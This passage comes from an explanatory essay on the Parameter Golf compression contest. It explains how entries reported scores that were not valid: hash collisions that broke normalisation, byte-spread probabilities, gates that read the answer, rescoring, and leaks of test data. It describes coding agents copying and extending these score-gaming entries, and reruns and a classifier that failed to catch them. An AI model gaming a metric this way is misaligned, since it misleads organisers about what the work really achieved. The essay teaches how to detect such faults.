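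OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244. The best valid result is 1.058 or 1.057, depending on whether one late entry is counted. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, analysed the contest's 2,037 pull requests (proposed code changes on GitHub) and reported 1.058 as the best score within the deadline. On 1 May the participant codemath3000 (2026) reported the late entry's score, 1.0565 averaged over three training runs, in *PR #2130 base + GPTQ_CALIBRATION_BATCHES=32*. The entry's standing was in dispute when cocohearts (2026), one of the organisers, audited 192 late entries, but Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that OpenAI accepted it.

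An improvement of 0.17 bits per byte makes a clear difference to the text a model writes. *Parameter Golf*, a history of the contest by the participant leon2k2k2k, includes samples from models at both ends of this range. The starting model's sentences sometimes broke down into one letter repeated dozens of times. A model scoring near 1.06 bits per byte wrote mostly grammatical news prose, though it still could not multiply 15 by 13.

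Some entrants claimed far lower scores. On 27 March, OpenAI's *Pull requests* page listed one entry at 0.0881 and another at 0.00000035. The test text is about 151 million bytes long, so the second score would mean compressing all of it into 53 bits, less than it takes to store seven letters. According to its title, that entry also rescored the text, so it may have had more than one fault. But both entries used n-gram counts, as did many others with implausible scores.

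### Hashed n-gram caches

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. An n-gram cache counts the runs in the text scored so far and uses the counts to predict the next token. If "New York" has occurred 20 times and "City" followed it 5 times, the cache gives "City" a probability of 5/20. The counts take up no room in the 16 MB file, because the program collects them during the evaluation. The idea itself is sound, because a receiver could collect the same counts from the text already decoded.

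The error came from how the entries stored the counts. A long text contains too many different runs of tokens for each to have its own counter, so the programs used hash tables. A hash function assigns each run to a slot in a fixed-size table. Sometimes different runs land in the same slot, which is called a collision, and the slot then holds the sum of their counts.

To score a token, the program hashed the preceding tokens (the context) to find a slot in a table and read the count stored there. It then hashed the context together with the correct next token and read a second count from another table. It divided the second count by the first, treated the result as the correct token's probability, and blended it with the neural model's. The program never looked up the other possible next tokens. This shortcut is harmless when the counts are exact, because the ratios for all possible next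 tokens then sum to 1, but hash collisions make them sum to more.

The size of the error follows from three numbers. Let n be how often the context has really occurred, V the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and L the average number of stray counts that other runs have added to a slot, assumed to be the same in both tables. The context's slot holds n + L. Each candidate's slot holds its true count plus L. The true counts of all V candidates sum to n, and their stray counts sum to V·L. The supposed probabilities therefore sum to

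Z = (n + V·L) / (n + L)

Without collisions L is 0 and Z is 1. As L grows, Z approaches V, because every candidate's ratio approaches 1.

The contest's original vocabulary had 1,024 tokens of about 2.4 bytes each, so the test text is roughly 63 million tokens long. If each table has 4.2 million slots, a slot has collected about 15 stray counts by the end of the text. For a context that has occurred twice, Z is then (2 + 1,024 × 15) / (2 + 15), or about 904.

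| Next token, after a context seen twice | Ratio used as a probability | Claimed cost in bits | Cost after dividing by 904 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the context both times | 17/17 | 0.00 | 9.8 |
| Never followed the context | 15/17 | 0.18 | 10.0 |

Choosing one of 1,024 tokens with no information takes exactly 10 bits, so the normalised table is almost worthless. Yet the invalid score is excellent for every token, and it improves as the table gets worse. With one stray count per slot instead of 15, the score for a token that never followed the context would rise to 1.58 bits, so an entrant who used the score to tune the table's size would tend to choose a size with more collisions.

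### One entry, rerun with the right denominator

Idan3011 (2026) suspected part of this problem in *Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU*. Over ten versions, the entry's score had fallen from 1.1855 to 0.2722 bits per byte. For the eleventh, Idan3011 replaced the single lookup with counts for all 1,024 tokens and described the result as a normalised distribution. The score rose to 0.3922, and Idan3011 attributed 0.12 of the earlier improvement to collisions.

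The eleventh version still contained the error. *Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization* (AnirudhRahul, 2026) found that the program fetched all 1,024 counts but divided the correct token's count by the context's count instead of by the sum of those counts. When AnirudhRahul corrected the denominator and reran the entry, the score rose from 0.3922 to 1.5134. The neural model scored 1.1474 without the cache, so the cache had made the predictions considerably worse. Idan3011 confirmed the mistake, reported corrected scores between about 1.23 and 1.51, and withdrew the entry.

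Both scores are close to what a cache with no predictive value would produce. The entry gave the cache and the neural model equal weight. If the cache assigns nearly 1 to every correct token, whatever that token is, the blend assigns it at least about one half, and the token takes at most about 1 bit to encode. At 2.4 bytes per token, that is 0.42 bits per byte, so a score of 0.3922 required hardly any prediction. With the right denominator, the cache assigns almost nothing to the correct token, and the blend cuts the neural model's probability roughly in half. This adds at most about 1 bit per token, or 0.42 bits per byte, compared with a measured increase of 0.37.

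Maio, a participant, recounts in *Return to the Competition* that the organisers retroactively banned n-gram caches on 27 March, the day of the rerun. The ban put Maio's entry, which scored 0.9642, at risk. The contest had started with incomplete rules. Participants later agreed on four conditions for a meaningful score. One is that each prediction must be a full set of probabilities summing to 1, and the other three concern the order in which a program scores text and learns from it.

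### Spreading a token's probability over its bytes

A month later, a second group of entries claimed scores between 0.90 and 1.014. They combined the neural model with PPM-D, a version of a 1980s compression method called prediction by partial matching. PPM-D counts which bytes have followed the last few bytes earlier in the text, and uses a shorter context when the longer one hasn't appeared before. This works well on repeated text. Once a novel has used a long Russian name a few times, for example, PPM-D can predict the spelling almost perfectly. Its probabilities for the 256 possible bytes do sum to 1, so the error this time was in the probabilities taken from the neural model.

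The neural model predicts tokens, and PPM-D predicts bytes. To average their predictions, the entrants spread each token's log-loss evenly over its bytes, so each byte of an n-byte token with probability p got the value p^(1/n). For example, each byte of a two-byte token with probability 0.25 got 0.5. Multiplying a token's byte values gives p, so the score didn't change when PPM-D was switched off, which made the method look safe.

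However, the shares are not probabilities, as leon2k2k2k explains in *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*. This report of 28 April credits the argument to another participant, sharpobject, and covers a group of entries that included one of leon2k2k2k's own. In a vocabulary of three tokens, for example, two might be two bytes long, start with "a" and have a probability of 0.25 each, while the third is the single byte "b", with a probability of 0.5. Each two-byte token contributes a share of 0.5 to "a", which gets 1 in total. The byte "b" gets 0.5, so the shares for the next byte sum to 1.5 instead of 1.

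The correct conversion adds up the probabilities of whole tokens. If π stands for the bytes of the current token decoded so far, the probability that the next byte is b is

p(b | π) = (total probability of tokens starting with πb) / (total probability of tokens starting with π)

In the example, the first byte is a with probability 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and b with probability 0.5. After an a, each of the two possible second bytes has a probability of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Each two-byte token then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which equals its original probability.

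In the discussion thread *Legality clarification*, a participant asked the organisers whether probabilities had to sum to 1 over tokens or over bytes, and suggested that the entries would be valid if bytes were meant. This assumed that the shares sum to 1 over bytes. The blended probabilities don't sum to 1 over tokens either. For example, if there are sixteen equally likely tokens, each a space followed by a different letter, each token has a probability of 1/16, and spreading it over the two bytes gives each byte a share of 0.25. A byte model with the same information gives the space a probability of 1 and each letter 1/16. Averaging the two equally gives the space 0.625 and each letter 0.156, so each token gets 0.098 and the sixteen tokens sum to 1.56. Each token now takes 3.36 bits instead of 4, although the byte model added no information.

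A receiver also couldn't work out the shares, because the first byte's share depends on the length and probability of the whole token, which the receiver doesn't know until the last byte arrives.

Leon2k2k2k traced the same effect in a real token, " today", which consists of a space and five letters. The table gives the loss on each byte, converted from nats to bits.

| Byte | Spread evenly | Spread, with PPM-D | Correct conversion | Correct, with PPM-D |
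|---|---|---|---|---|
| space | 2.13 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| t | 2.13 | 2.18 | 2.19 | 2.24 |
| o | 2.13 | 2.18 | 3.45 | 3.37 |
| d | 2.13 | 2.28 | 7.13 | 7.22 |
| a | 2.13 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| y | 2.13 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Total | 12.77 | 7.01 | 12.77 | 13.02 |

The neural model was almost certain of the space, and of the last two letters given "tod". It was mainly uncertain about the letters in between, especially the d. Spreading moved some of the bits for those letters onto the three easy bytes. PPM-D was also confident about the easy bytes, and the blend gave it a high weight wherever it was confident, so it appeared to save about 2 bits on each by removing bits that the spreading had added.

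The neural model alone scored 1.0834 bits per byte. Adding PPM-D to the evenly spread shares lowered this to 1.0324, but adding the same PPM-D to correctly converted probabilities raised it to 1.1214. The apparent gain of 0.051 was therefore an artefact, and the correct calculation gave a loss of 0.038. Both mixtures used the same rule for weighting the two models. A rule designed for the correct probabilities might do better, and one that gave PPM-D no weight would at least avoid the loss, so the result doesn't rule out that byte counts could help a neural model.

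### What properly normalised counts can add

Ordinary compressors have used counts for decades, and their files can be decompressed. A compressor only has to make the denominator equal the sum of the numerators over all candidates, as Laplace's rule does.

A common way to combine counts with a neural model is to treat the model's prediction as a few extra observations:

(count of the candidate + c × the model's probability) / (count of the context + c)

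If the counts are exact and c is the same for every candidate, the numerators sum to the count of the context plus c, and the total is 1. If c depends on the candidate's own count, the total may not be 1. A participant called immartian made this mistake and corrected it in a commit (a recorded change to the code) that GitHub lists under a pull request by sofiabod (2026). The corrected version, in which c depends only on how often the context has occurred, improved the score by 0.38% over the best fixed value of c.

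AnirudhRahul (2026), in *1.1109 BPB FullGPTQ XSA11 + online (legal) ngram augment*, instead rescaled the probabilities so that they sum to one. At each position, the program uses the counts to pick at most one likely token, the hint, before it looks at the correct one. It multiplies the hint's probability by e^β, where β sets the strength of the boost, and divides all the probabilities by their new sum. Suppose the neural model gives the hint a probability of 0.3 and e^β is 2. The new sum is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. If the hint is right, the token takes 0.62 fewer bits to encode than before, and if it is wrong, the correct token takes 0.38 more. The boost therefore saves bits on average only if such hints are right more than 38% of the time, compared with the 30% the model assigned. Without the division, a wrong hint would add no bits, so the program could boost any token without worsening its score.

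This lowered the average score over four training runs from 1.1137 to 1.1109. In other experiments, AnirudhRahul usually saw gains of 0.003 to 0.004. A later version of the program had a different fault, because some kinds of hint depended on the token to be predicted. A version without those hints is part of codemath3000's record at 1.0565. The gain from valid counts was less than a hundredth of what Idan3011's cache had seemed to provide. leon2k2k2k explains that counts are most useful where the text is repetitive, and a well-trained model is already confident in most of those places.

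Paudel and Sheshappanavar came to a much more favourable conclusion. Among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10, those with n-gram backoff, which uses shorter contexts when a longer one is missing, scored 0.080 lower on average than those without. They call backoff the only technique with a clear gain among competitive entries. But entrants reported most of the scores in their data themselves, and OpenAI had verified only 61. Paudel and Sheshappanavar removed 48 entries that scored below 0.9 because they suspected these models had trained on the test text, but that cut-off would still let in an invalid byte mixture with a score of 0.95. The gain of 0.080 is also more than twenty times what AnirudhRahul measured with normalised probabilities, so at least part of it probably comes from probabilities that do not sum to one. Testing this would require rerunning the entries and checking the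 sums.

### How coding agents spread the invalid entries

The contest drew more than 1,000 participants, and the vast majority of submitters mentioned using coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, many submissions were small changes to the top entries. This spread good ideas quickly, but also bad ones. When an entry that broke the rules scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied the idea and developed it further. In the group with the byte-spreading error, leon2k2k2k counted nine pull requests built on the same scoring method, with the formula copied word for word.

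An agent told to lower its score has no reason to distrust a public entry with a much lower score. The genetic algorithm of Abudy and colleagues exploited an incomplete score in the same way, but here many people and programs were searching, and the leaderboard guided what each tried next. An entry could also break the rules while appearing to follow them. Idan3011's description listed normalised distributions among the rules the entry met, so an agent reading it would have found nothing wrong.

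At times OpenAI received hundreds of submissions a day, too many to inspect by hand, so it built a bot on its own coding agent, Codex, to flag entries for human review. The organisers reran every entry that reached the official leaderboard. Rerunning a program confirms that it prints the claimed score, but doesn't reveal a wrong denominator, because the program prints the same wrong score every time.

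Reviews that rely on familiar patterns in the code have a similar weakness. A participant ran an automatic classifier on AnirudhRahul's corrected rerun, which was in a folder with "Normalized_Ngram" in its name. The rerun contained an n-gram cache and was meant to show that the cache made the results worse. The classifier labeled it a purely neural model with no n-gram cache and recommended accepting it, subject to the usual checks.

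### Checking the sum

Given everything the receiver has at a certain point, the probabilities of all possible next outcomes must sum to at most 1. A reviewer can check this directly by stopping the scoring program at some position, presenting each candidate in turn as if it were the correct one, and adding up the probabilities that the program actually uses in its score. Idan3011's program did compute counts for every token, so a reviewer who had instead summed a properly normalised table elsewhere in the code would have missed the faulty division. For the byte mixtures, the reviewer has to present whole tokens, because the share of each byte depends on the token it belongs to.

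The check takes almost no extra computation for the neural model alone, because its final step, called a softmax, already divides by the sum over the vocabulary. Checking a cache takes a lookup for every candidate token, or 1,024 per position instead of one. That is about 64 billion lookups for the test text with a single context length. With the later vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, which average 3.7 bytes, the total would be over 330 billion. Even so, the check was feasible in this contest. Idan3011's program fetched all 1,024 counts and finished its evaluation in 193 seconds, and adding them up would have taken little more time. A reviewer can also test a few hundred positions at random, which is enough to expose a cache whose sums are typically in the hundreds, though it could miss an error that occurs only in rare contexts.

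The other check is to compress a piece of the text into a real file, give the file to a separate decoder, and compare the result with the original. An arithmetic coder cannot fit four stretches of length 0.9 between 0 and 1 without overlap, so the programmer has to normalise the probabilities to make the file readable, and the file then has its true size. This check is slower because a decoder has to recover each token before it can predict the next, while a scoring program has the whole text and can process many positions at once. The decoder also has to match the encoder's probabilities exactly, which is difficult if the two run on different hardware. Testing a short excerpt saves time, but the excerpt should include text from late in the run, when caches are fuller and collisions are most frequent. Decoding can also expose a program that has already seen the next token, which summing the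 probabilities cannot. Such a program can give that token a probability of 1 and every other token 0, so the sum is exactly 1, but a separate decoder cannot reproduce those probabilities without already having the token.

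## Predictions that use the answer before it is sent

A predictor can give proper probabilities at every step and still earn a score for a code that no receiver could decode, because the predictor used information the receiver lacks. Under the causal condition, the probabilities for item k may depend only on what the receiver has by then, which is the program, anything the two sides shared beforehand, and the items decoded so far. Two texts that agree on their first k-1 items must therefore get the same distribution for item k, whatever follows.

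Suppose a text consists of the letters a, b and c, equally likely and in random order. Each letter takes log2 3, or 1.58 bits, and no decodable code does better on average. Now suppose the program can check whether the next letter is c before predicting it. It gives c a probability of 1 if the next letter is c, and otherwise gives a and b a probability of 1/2 each. Both distributions sum to 1. For the message "acb" the program reports 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 bits, although distinguishing the 27 equally likely three-letter messages takes 4.75 bits.

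The receiver doesn't know which of the two distributions to use. Someone would have to send that information as well, and its cost is exactly what the peek appeared to save:

| Next letter | Reported cost in bits | Cost of telling the receiver whether it is c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| b | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| c | 0.00 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

Both distributions sum to 1, so checking either total doesn't reveal the problem. A reviewer can find it by rerunning the program with each possible letter in the next position. The probabilities used to score those letters are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which sum to 2 instead of 1.

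### A gate that read the next token

In the Parameter Golf contest, such peeks were usually harder to see. Entrants who claimed a new best score began their titles with "Record". One such entry, *Record* (abaybektursun, 2026), used AnirudhRahul's method of boosting the probability of one likely token, the hint, and rescaling the others. Some hints came from long runs of preceding tokens, while others were guesses about the rest of the current word or about the next word. A guess about the rest of a word is useful only in the middle of a word, so a gate controlled when the program used it. The guess came from earlier text, but the gate checked whether the next token, the one being predicted, continued the word.

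In the previous section's example, boosting a hint with a probability of 0.3 saves 0.62 bits if it is right and adds 0.38 if it is wrong. If the 0.3 is accurate, the boost adds 0.08 bits on average. Now suppose that half of all tokens in this position continue the word, and the gate opens only for those. The hint is then right 60% of the time, and the boost appears to save 0.22 bits on average.

Another participant, Gusanidas, found the fault in review. After abaybektursun removed the two faulty kinds of hint, the gain from all hints fell from 0.0029 to 0.00014 bits per byte. Versions of the gate that used only earlier tokens made the score worse, so the faulty hints had helped only because the gate used the answer before it was sent.

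The same gate reappeared about three weeks later in *Record* (ndokutovich, 2026), an entry that scored 1.0585. A first reviewer questioned the entry's timing but thought its hints depended only on earlier tokens. Leon2k2k2k then found that every token at which the gate opened continued a word, compared with about 48% of all test tokens. No program could achieve that from the preceding text alone. Because the split is so even, knowing whether each token continues a word is worth up to one bit per token. Tokens in this version of the test text averaged about 3.2 bytes, so that is up to about 0.32 bits per byte. A good model can guess much of this information from context, but the gate probably revealed far more than the program used.

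The entry also computed all its hints before the clock for the ten-minute evaluation started. ndokutovich argued that this was preparation, like loading the model, but a receiver couldn't do it, because the hints are computed from text that hasn't arrived yet. With the hints included, the evaluation would have taken about 743 seconds instead of the permitted 600. The organiser cocohearts ruled against the entry because of the timing and also raised the gate as a concern. On 1 May, Asenjo (2026), in *SP8192 V21 + Inside-timer N-gram TTT (no Gated XSA)*, moved the hint computation into the timed evaluation and stated that the hints used only earlier tokens, but the accompanying code still contained the gate.

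### Rescoring text already learned from

An n-gram cache is empty at the start of a text, so it predicts the early parts badly. In himanshudongre's entry (2026, in *Record*), the first of 63 chunks of text scored 1.15 bits per byte and the last scored 0.12. The program therefore went through the text once to fill the cache, then rescored the first 15 chunks with the full cache. The final score was 0.1434.

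A reviewer objected that the cache now held statistics from text that came after the rescored chunks. himanshudongre replied that the neural model never changed and that the cache contained only frequencies, with no record of which predictions had been right. The second pass was like rereading the first chapter of a book after finishing it. A receiver couldn't do this, because it would have to decode the rescored chunks before it had the later text.

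The ten binary digits from the first section show what the second pass leaves out. Predicting each digit from the earlier ones took 8.95 bits. Scoring them again with the final frequency of eight 1s in ten takes 7.22 bits, which is the second half of a two-part code without the 3.17 bits that specified the coin. The omission is small for one frequency, but a cache stores millions of counts. If it records runs so long that each occurs only once in the text, the cache contains the whole text, its counts give every next token a probability of 1, and the second pass takes zero bits.

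The organiser valerio-oai closed the entry because the second pass evaluated tokens that the program had learned from in the first pass. The same ruling closed an entry by aamodbhatt (*Record*, 2026) that scored 0.118 with its cache, while the same models scored about 1.16 without it. The second pass can't explain most of that difference, since himanshudongre's last chunk had already reached 0.12 in the first pass. Scores that improve this much as a cache fills suggest that hash collisions also contributed.

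Neural networks can also use the answer early by training their weights on it. *Record* (minh-stakc, 2026) trained small sets of extra weights on each test document for several epochs, or rounds. It scored the document in every epoch but counted only the scores from the last one, and the result fell from 1.1264 to 0.8186. Valerio-oai ruled this equivalent to training on the test.

### Adapters fitted to the tokens they score

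A method called SLOT uses the tokens being predicted to adjust a small adapter, a set of extra numbers that corrects a model's predictions. The model reads the test text in overlapping windows and is scored only on the new tokens at the end of each. In the version Maio used, the model's own weights stayed fixed. For each window, the program adjusted the adapter's 1,536 numbers step by step to lower the log-loss on the 96 new tokens, then scored those same tokens using the adjusted adapter.

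Maio's score fell from 1.1229 without SLOT to 0.8637 with 24 steps per window and 0.7406 with 48. A single run with 64 steps reached 0.6633. The AI models that Maio consulted had predicted that the gains would level off after about 30 steps, but the adapter has plenty of room to store the answers. At 2.4 bytes per token, 96 tokens make up about 230 bytes, which the model alone can encode in roughly 260 bits. Sending the adapter would take 1,536 bits even at one bit per number, about six times as many as the model needs to encode the text without it.

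A participant exposed the fault in pull request 1240 with a flip test. The test changes one target token, runs the program again and checks whether predictions that should not depend on that token have changed. In *Record*, resouer (2026) reports that those predictions changed in all 240 pairs tested. In the causal version of SLOT that resouer proposed, the program fits the adapter only to tokens it has already scored in earlier windows. A receiver also has those tokens, so it can fit the same adapter.

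This removed the benefit for Maio. Causal SLOT with 48 steps scored 1.1775, against 1.1602 for the same model without it. Lower is better, so the score was worse by 0.017, though Maio describes the difference as a small improvement.

Resouer's next entry, also titled *Record* (2026), seemed to do much better with causal SLOT, lowering the score from 1.0925 to 1.0046. Its description addressed each condition for a valid entry, and according to a note with the code, it had passed the flip test. It still had two leaks. One arose because the program, to save time, processed 32 overlapping windows at once and fitted one shared adapter to them. The adapter was therefore fitted to tokens that counted as already scored for a later window but that an earlier window in the same batch had yet to score. Fitting an adapter to each window separately removes most of the gain. A flip test on one window at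 a time would miss this leak, because the information passes between windows.

The other, simpler leak was that the program trained the model on the whole test text for six epochs before any scoring. Agents had helped invalid methods spread through the contest, but a participant called ClassicLarry found this leak by asking a coding agent whether the program looked at the answers before testing on them. ClassicLarry remarked that agents could immediately find a fault in every entry below 1.05 that ClassicLarry had seen. Resouer confirmed both leaks and withdrew the entry.

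### Leaks inside the model

The leaks described so far were in the programs around the model. The model itself can also break the causal condition if information from later tokens reaches the calculation for earlier ones. Transformers prevent this with a mask that hides later tokens from each position, and developers often check only the mask. But many newer models combine attention, which the mask controls, with other operations that carry information along the text, and the mask does not affect those.

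Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, propose a flip test for the model alone. They run the model on two texts that differ only in the last token and compare each layer's output at every earlier position. The differences are exactly zero if the model is causal. If it leaks, the first layer with a difference shows where the fault is. When they planted 192 faults in eight public models, the test found the right layer every time, while inspecting the masks found none.

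It also found real leaks in the public code for two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H. Both process text in chunks, and an error in the step that links the chunks let later tokens affect earlier ones. The leak starts at the first chunk boundary, after 256 tokens in Zamba2 and 128 in Nemotron-H, so a test on a shorter text would miss it. Correcting the code removed the leak. A leak like this improves a model's score on finished text, but it can't help the model write, because the later tokens don't exist yet.

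### Learning that a receiver can repeat

The contest allowed test-time training, which means updating a model during its evaluation, as long as the program scored each part of the test text before learning from it. Such a program divides a document into chunks, scores the first with the original model, trains on that chunk, scores the second with the updated model, and so on. OpenAI singled out an early entry by a participant called samacqua that worked this way and discarded its updates at the end of each document.

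A receiver can repeat every step. It decodes the first chunk token by token with the original model, then trains on that chunk exactly as the sender did, which gives it the weights it needs to decode the second. This is the prequential code that Alice and Bob used to send labels. The program may train on a chunk several times, as Maio's did with three rounds per chunk, because the score for that chunk is already final. The rejected entry by minh-stakc also trained for several rounds, but it replaced the earlier scores with later ones.

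The contest's later entries learned at two levels, as leon2k2k2k describes. Small adapters adjusted to each document and were then reset. After a first batch of documents, the program also updated the main weights, using all the documents scored so far. A receiver could make the same updates because it would already have decoded those documents.

In practice, the receiver would also have to reproduce the training exactly, which is harder than running a fixed model. abaybektursun found that two versions of PyTorch, the software library used for training, differed in the last binary digit of some intermediate values. Over about 5,000 training steps, these differences grew until the compressed weights differed in size by about 60 kilobytes. The contest never required a working decoder, so treating its score-first results as decodable assumes that both sides run identical software on suitable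 hardware.

Score-first learning helps much less than the invalid methods seemed to. According to a participant's note linked to abaybektursun's entry, it improved a strong entry from early April by 0.003 bits per byte. That gain is a rough guide to how much a model that already predicts a text well can still learn from the text's earlier parts.

### The four rules

The four conditions that participants agreed on come from a GitHub discussion, Issue 1017. Reviewers then used them to judge entries.

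| Rule | What it requires | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Causal dependence | The probabilities for a token depend only on the submitted file and the tokens before it | Gates that read the next token; adapters fitted to the tokens they score |
| Full distribution | The probabilities of all possible tokens sum to 1 | Hashed caches with too large a sum; log-loss spread evenly over bytes |
| Score before update | The program scores a chunk before it trains on that chunk | Training on the test text before scoring it |
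| Single pass | The program scores each token exactly once | Rescoring with a full cache or with retrained weights |

If followed strictly, the first two rules are enough to guarantee that a receiver can read the code. For example, a cache filled with later text already breaks the first rule. The last two rules are easier to check, because a reviewer can look at the order of operations in the program without working out everything a probability depends on.

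The single-pass rule also stops a program from choosing among scores after seeing the answer. Suppose one model gives heads a probability of 0.9 and another gives tails 0.9. Each is a valid predictor of a coin toss. If the program keeps the better score for each toss, it reports 0.15 bits per toss even for a fair coin, because the score omits the bits needed to tell the receiver which model to use.

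### Text that can be restored exactly

The four rules concern the tokens, but the receiver has to recover the original text. A vocabulary normally needs separate entries for "the", "The" and "THE", which wastes space in a small model. To avoid this, one contest submission converted all the text to lower case before tokenizing it. According to leon2k2k2k, a ruling in the contest made this illegal because it permanently destroys the capitals. The receiver couldn't tell "Polish" from "polish". The model no longer had to predict the capitals, but the score still divided its bits by the length of the original text, which included them.

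A participant called romeerp found a lossless alternative, CaseOps, which also uses lower-case words but adds markers for the capitals. "The NASA launched." becomes "TITLE the ALLCAPS nasa launched.", where each marker is a single token. The receiver can reverse the change exactly. The model has to predict the markers, which adds bits, but capitals mostly follow regular patterns, so the markers add few. The organisers accepted the method, and OpenAI later praised it.

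The byte count still has to come from the original text. "The NASA launched." has 18 bytes, so if a model encodes it in 20 bits, it scores 1.11 bits per byte. Counting the two markers as two more bytes would lower this to 1.00 without changing the message. CaseOps entries avoided this error by storing the original byte counts in a separate file.

### Test documents in the training data

CaseOps required entrants to prepare their data again, and most copied a script that started the training data at document 10,000 by default. The test set was documents 0 to 49,999 of the same collection, so 40,000 of the 50,000 test documents were also in the training data.

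Leon2k2k2k checked 34 entries that used CaseOps or led up to those that did, and recorded the results in a code change linked to ndokutovich's entry. Twenty-five had the leak, eight were clean, and one reused a model from an entry with the leak. The leak first appeared on 19 April. On 27 April another participant avoided it by downloading a correctly divided dataset, but an entry submitted the same day reintroduced it by running the script again. Most entrants had inherited the data without knowing about the leak. It was discovered around the deadline, when several entries scored far below the previous best of 1.0576, including one at 1.0435.

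Unlike the peeks, this leak leaves the message decodable. The receiver gets the finished model before the message starts, and each prediction depends only on that model and the earlier tokens. All four rules can hold, and the reported bits can be the true length of the message. But the receiver already has some information about the text in the model's weights. Grünwald's counting argument applies only to a code fixed before anyone has seen the data, which excludes a model trained on the test documents. In the extreme case, a model that has memorised the text could encode it in almost no bits. Adding the model's size to the score would penalise memorising, but the contest only limited that size.

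The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would predict new text, which is what the test was meant to measure. Nobody has established how much of the improvement came from the leak. The leak's effect may be modest, because the 40,000 documents were only about half a percent of the 8.2 million available for training, and a ten-minute run had little time to memorise them. But the best entries differed by only thousandths of a bit per byte, so even a small benefit could change their order.

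A flip test can't detect this fault because the weights are already fixed when the test runs, so changing a later token doesn't affect earlier predictions. A reviewer has to compare the training and test documents, as leon2k2k2k did by tracing the scripts, or test the model on text written after its training data were collected. Huang and colleagues chose recent text for that reason when they compared compression with benchmark scores.

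## Information hidden in the decompressor or outside the file

A model trained on the test documents gives the receiver information about them that isn't counted in the compressed size. People who write compression programs have done this more directly by storing data in the decompressor, file names and file lengths, so that a file seems to shrink when nothing has been compressed. Grünwald's counting argument shows how rarely a random file can really be compressed, and therefore when to suspect a trick.

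### How many files can shrink

There are 2^n files of n bits. A lossless compressor must turn each one into a different compressed file, but only 2^(n-k+1) - 1 files have n-k bits or fewer. Any fixed lossless compressor therefore shortens fewer than one in 2^(k-1) of the n-bit files by k bits or more.

For example, there are eight three-bit files and only seven shorter ones: the empty file, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. At least one of the eight cannot shrink, and at most three can shrink by two bits or more. With k = 80, or ten bytes, the limit is one file in 6 × 10^23. The limit doesn't depend on n, so a random gigabyte is no easier to shorten by ten bytes than a random kilobyte. Ordinary files consist of whole bytes, so there are fewer shorter files to compress them into. According to the Hutter Prize FAQ, less than 0.4% of files can shrink by one byte.

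This count leaves out the information carried by the compressed file's length. A receiver can tell the file 0 from the file 00 only because the file system records each file's length. With a prefix code, which needs no such record, at most one file in 2^k can shrink by k or more bits, half as many as this count allows. The omitted information is negligible for one file, but it adds up when a sender uses hundreds.

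No program can get past the limit by compressing its own output again. *Compression of random data* (2015) points out that a program able to shorten every file could be run repeatedly until one bit was left, but only two one-bit files exist. In 1992, WEB Technologies advertised a program that would shrink any file above 64 KB to a sixteenth of its size, and could then shrink the result. When a reporter for *Byte* magazine tested it, the decompressed files did not resemble the originals, and the company later dropped the product. Another program, OWS, did restore files. According to Jean-loup Gailly, who maintained the FAQ of the newsgroup comp.compression, it only recorded which parts of the disk held the original data, and it failed once another file had overwritten them.

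### A random file in 219 pieces

Mike Goldman offered $5,000 on the same newsgroup to anyone who could compress a random file. A contestant paid a $100 deposit and chose the file's length, and Goldman then generated the file. To win, the contestant had to send back a decompressor and a compressed file that together were smaller than the original and could restore it.

A contestant is unlikely to win under these terms, even though they can write the decompressor after seeing the file. *Compression of random data* notes that only one file has to shrink, so the impossibility of shrinking every file doesn't rule out a win, and that Goldman didn't specify a programming language. But once the language is fixed, the decompressor and the compressed file together form a message in that language, and there are too few short messages to cover more than a small fraction of possible files. For a decompressor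 of any given length, the chance that some such message reproduces a random file and is at least a byte shorter is below one in 255. The real chance is far lower, because few strings of bytes are working programs. A contestant who risked $100 to win $5,000 needed a chance of about 2% to break even. Choosing the language after seeing the file would help only a little, since a choice among 16 languages gives the receiver just 4 bits.

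In March 2001 Patrick Craig asked for a file of 3,145,728 bytes and for permission to send several compressed files instead of one. Goldman agreed. *Coding challenge goes wrong* (Toohey, 2025) describes how Craig then cut the file into 219 pieces at places where the character "5" occurred and left out those 5s. His decompressor joined the pieces in order and put a 5 back at each join. This required no pattern in the file, since a random file of that size contains any given byte about 12,000 times.

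The decompressor used the lengths of the pieces to work out where each 5 belonged, but Craig's total didn't include those lengths. In a single file, he would have had to list the positions. Specifying one position among 3,145,728 takes 21.6 bits, while leaving out a 5 saves only 8 bits. A list of 200 positions takes somewhat fewer bits per entry because their order doesn't matter, but it still takes 384 bytes to save 200.

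| Item | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Original file | 3,145,728 |
| Craig's pieces | 3,145,528 |
| Decompressor | 156 |
| Craig's total | 3,145,684 |
| List of 200 positions | 384 |
| Total including the list | 3,146,068 |

Craig's total is 44 bytes smaller than the original, but adding the list of cut positions makes it 340 bytes larger. The sizes that Toohey quotes imply 200 missing characters, although 219 pieces would have 218 joins. Using 218 gives almost the same result. Craig could have chosen cuts whose positions take fewer bits to list, but the list would normally still take more than the 8 bits saved per cut.

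Goldman refused to pay. He argued that "EOF [end of file] does not consume less space than '5'" and that Craig had moved data into another part of the file system. Craig replied that the challenge had "nothing to do with compressing data" and required only that the files add up to less than the original. Goldman threatened legal action. Craig withdrew his claim, and Goldman kept the $100.

Goldman was right that Craig had not compressed anything. Steve D'Aprano, in a message quoted in *Compression of random binary data* (Jollans, 2017), likewise points out that the contents of the files and the information in the file system together exceed the original. But Craig had met the terms as written, including the change Goldman had accepted. One participant in the newsgroup debate had little sympathy for Goldman, who had himself been trying to trick naive people into a bet they could not win. Goldman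 could have prevented the dispute by insisting on one file, or by counting the name and length of every file as well as its contents.

### A program that compresses everything

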